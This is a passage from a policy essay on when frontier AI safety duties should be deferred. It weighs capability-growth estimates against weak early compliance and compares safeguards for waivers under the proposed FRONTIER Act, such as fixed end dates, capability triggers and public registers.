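These figures need caution. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and leading models had reached that level by spring 2026, so the most recent growth rate is uncertain. Anthropic's estimate comes from a company that builds such models, though AISI's May estimate was close, at 4.2 months on a stricter measure that requires success 80% of the time. A model that can work on a task for eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. The 24-month column in particular assumes that a fast trend continues for another two years.

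Even the slowest rate of improvement matters over a one-year deferral. A developer's models could be handling short tasks under close supervision when a law passes, and working alone for most of a day by the time the developer's first framework is due. The problem remains for developers behind the frontier, because a developer that stays six months behind improves as fast as the leaders.

Companies can reply that faster AI progress does not help them hire and train safety staff any faster. It can also make a hastily written standard obsolete before anyone has used it. These are good reasons for a short deferral, with updates to the standard afterward, but they do not justify applying the SANDBOX Act's two-year periods to frontier safety rules.

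### When waiting is the better choice

Rules can also fail because they begin too early, and Bullock gives two examples from the state laws. He writes that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. He also expects auditors in Illinois to compete on leniency, because developers will choose and pay them and the standards are loosely worded. He raised the same worry about Anthropic's draft bill.

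If he is right, early enforcement could produce paperwork that reassures the public without making anyone safer. It could also create a group of auditors who profit from weak standards and oppose stronger ones. A company that has just become large would pay as much for a useless audit as for a useful one, and it could have spent that money on a security engineer.

However, Bullock proposes giving a capable federal agency the power to set standards rather than waiting. Another year's delay would not improve xAI's framework if California still lacked the power to require a better one. Even a weak framework has some value, because outsiders can compare it with other developers' frameworks, as Bullock did. Reporting stolen model weights requires no audit profession and hardly any technical standards.

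The case for waiting is therefore strong only when the duty depends on standards or specialists that do not exist yet, somebody is responsible for producing them, and that work has a deadline. The FRONTIER Act meets these conditions fairly well for frameworks but not for licensed verifiers, where the wait is open-ended.

### Safeguards compared

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
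| Fixed end date | A deferral that waits indefinitely for an agency or a market | Legislators can still move the date |
| No renewal | Temporary relief that becomes permanent | It ignores hardship that lasts longer than expected |
| Capability trigger | A dangerous model arriving during the relief | A developer may avoid tests that would end its relief |
| Public register of waivers | Favoritism and quiet extensions | It can reveal which companies have weak security |

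A fixed end date is the simplest of these and should be part of every deferral. The duty then begins on that date even if officials do nothing, and anyone who wants more delay has to persuade the legislature to vote for it.

A complete ban on renewals would be too strict for waivers. A start-up might lose its only qualified auditor a month before its waiver ended, through no fault of its own. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can renew a final emergency order only with a new finding. Officials who release a developer from a safety duty should have to meet a similar standard. For example, a law could allow a six-month waiver and one renewal of up to six months, with a new explanation of why the relief was still safe.

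A capability trigger addresses the problem of speed most directly. Heron might have a year to arrange its first audit, but lose the remaining time if tests showed that its model could carry out a long cyberattack without help. The trigger would work better if a government body such as CAISI ran the tests. It would also need to give Heron a short time to respond, perhaps 30 days, because hiring an auditor takes time. If Heron planned to publish the model's weights, the trigger would have to apply before release.

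A public register would cost little to run while there are so few frontier developers. It could list each company with a waiver, the duty involved, the conditions and the end date. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would publish the names of registered large developers, but would not have to publish which of them had obtained a different schedule for reporting risks from internal use. Publishing those decisions too would let Congress and competitors see whether one company was getting special treatment. Details of a security waiver should go to Congress confidentially, because thieves could use a public entry to choose which laboratory to attack.
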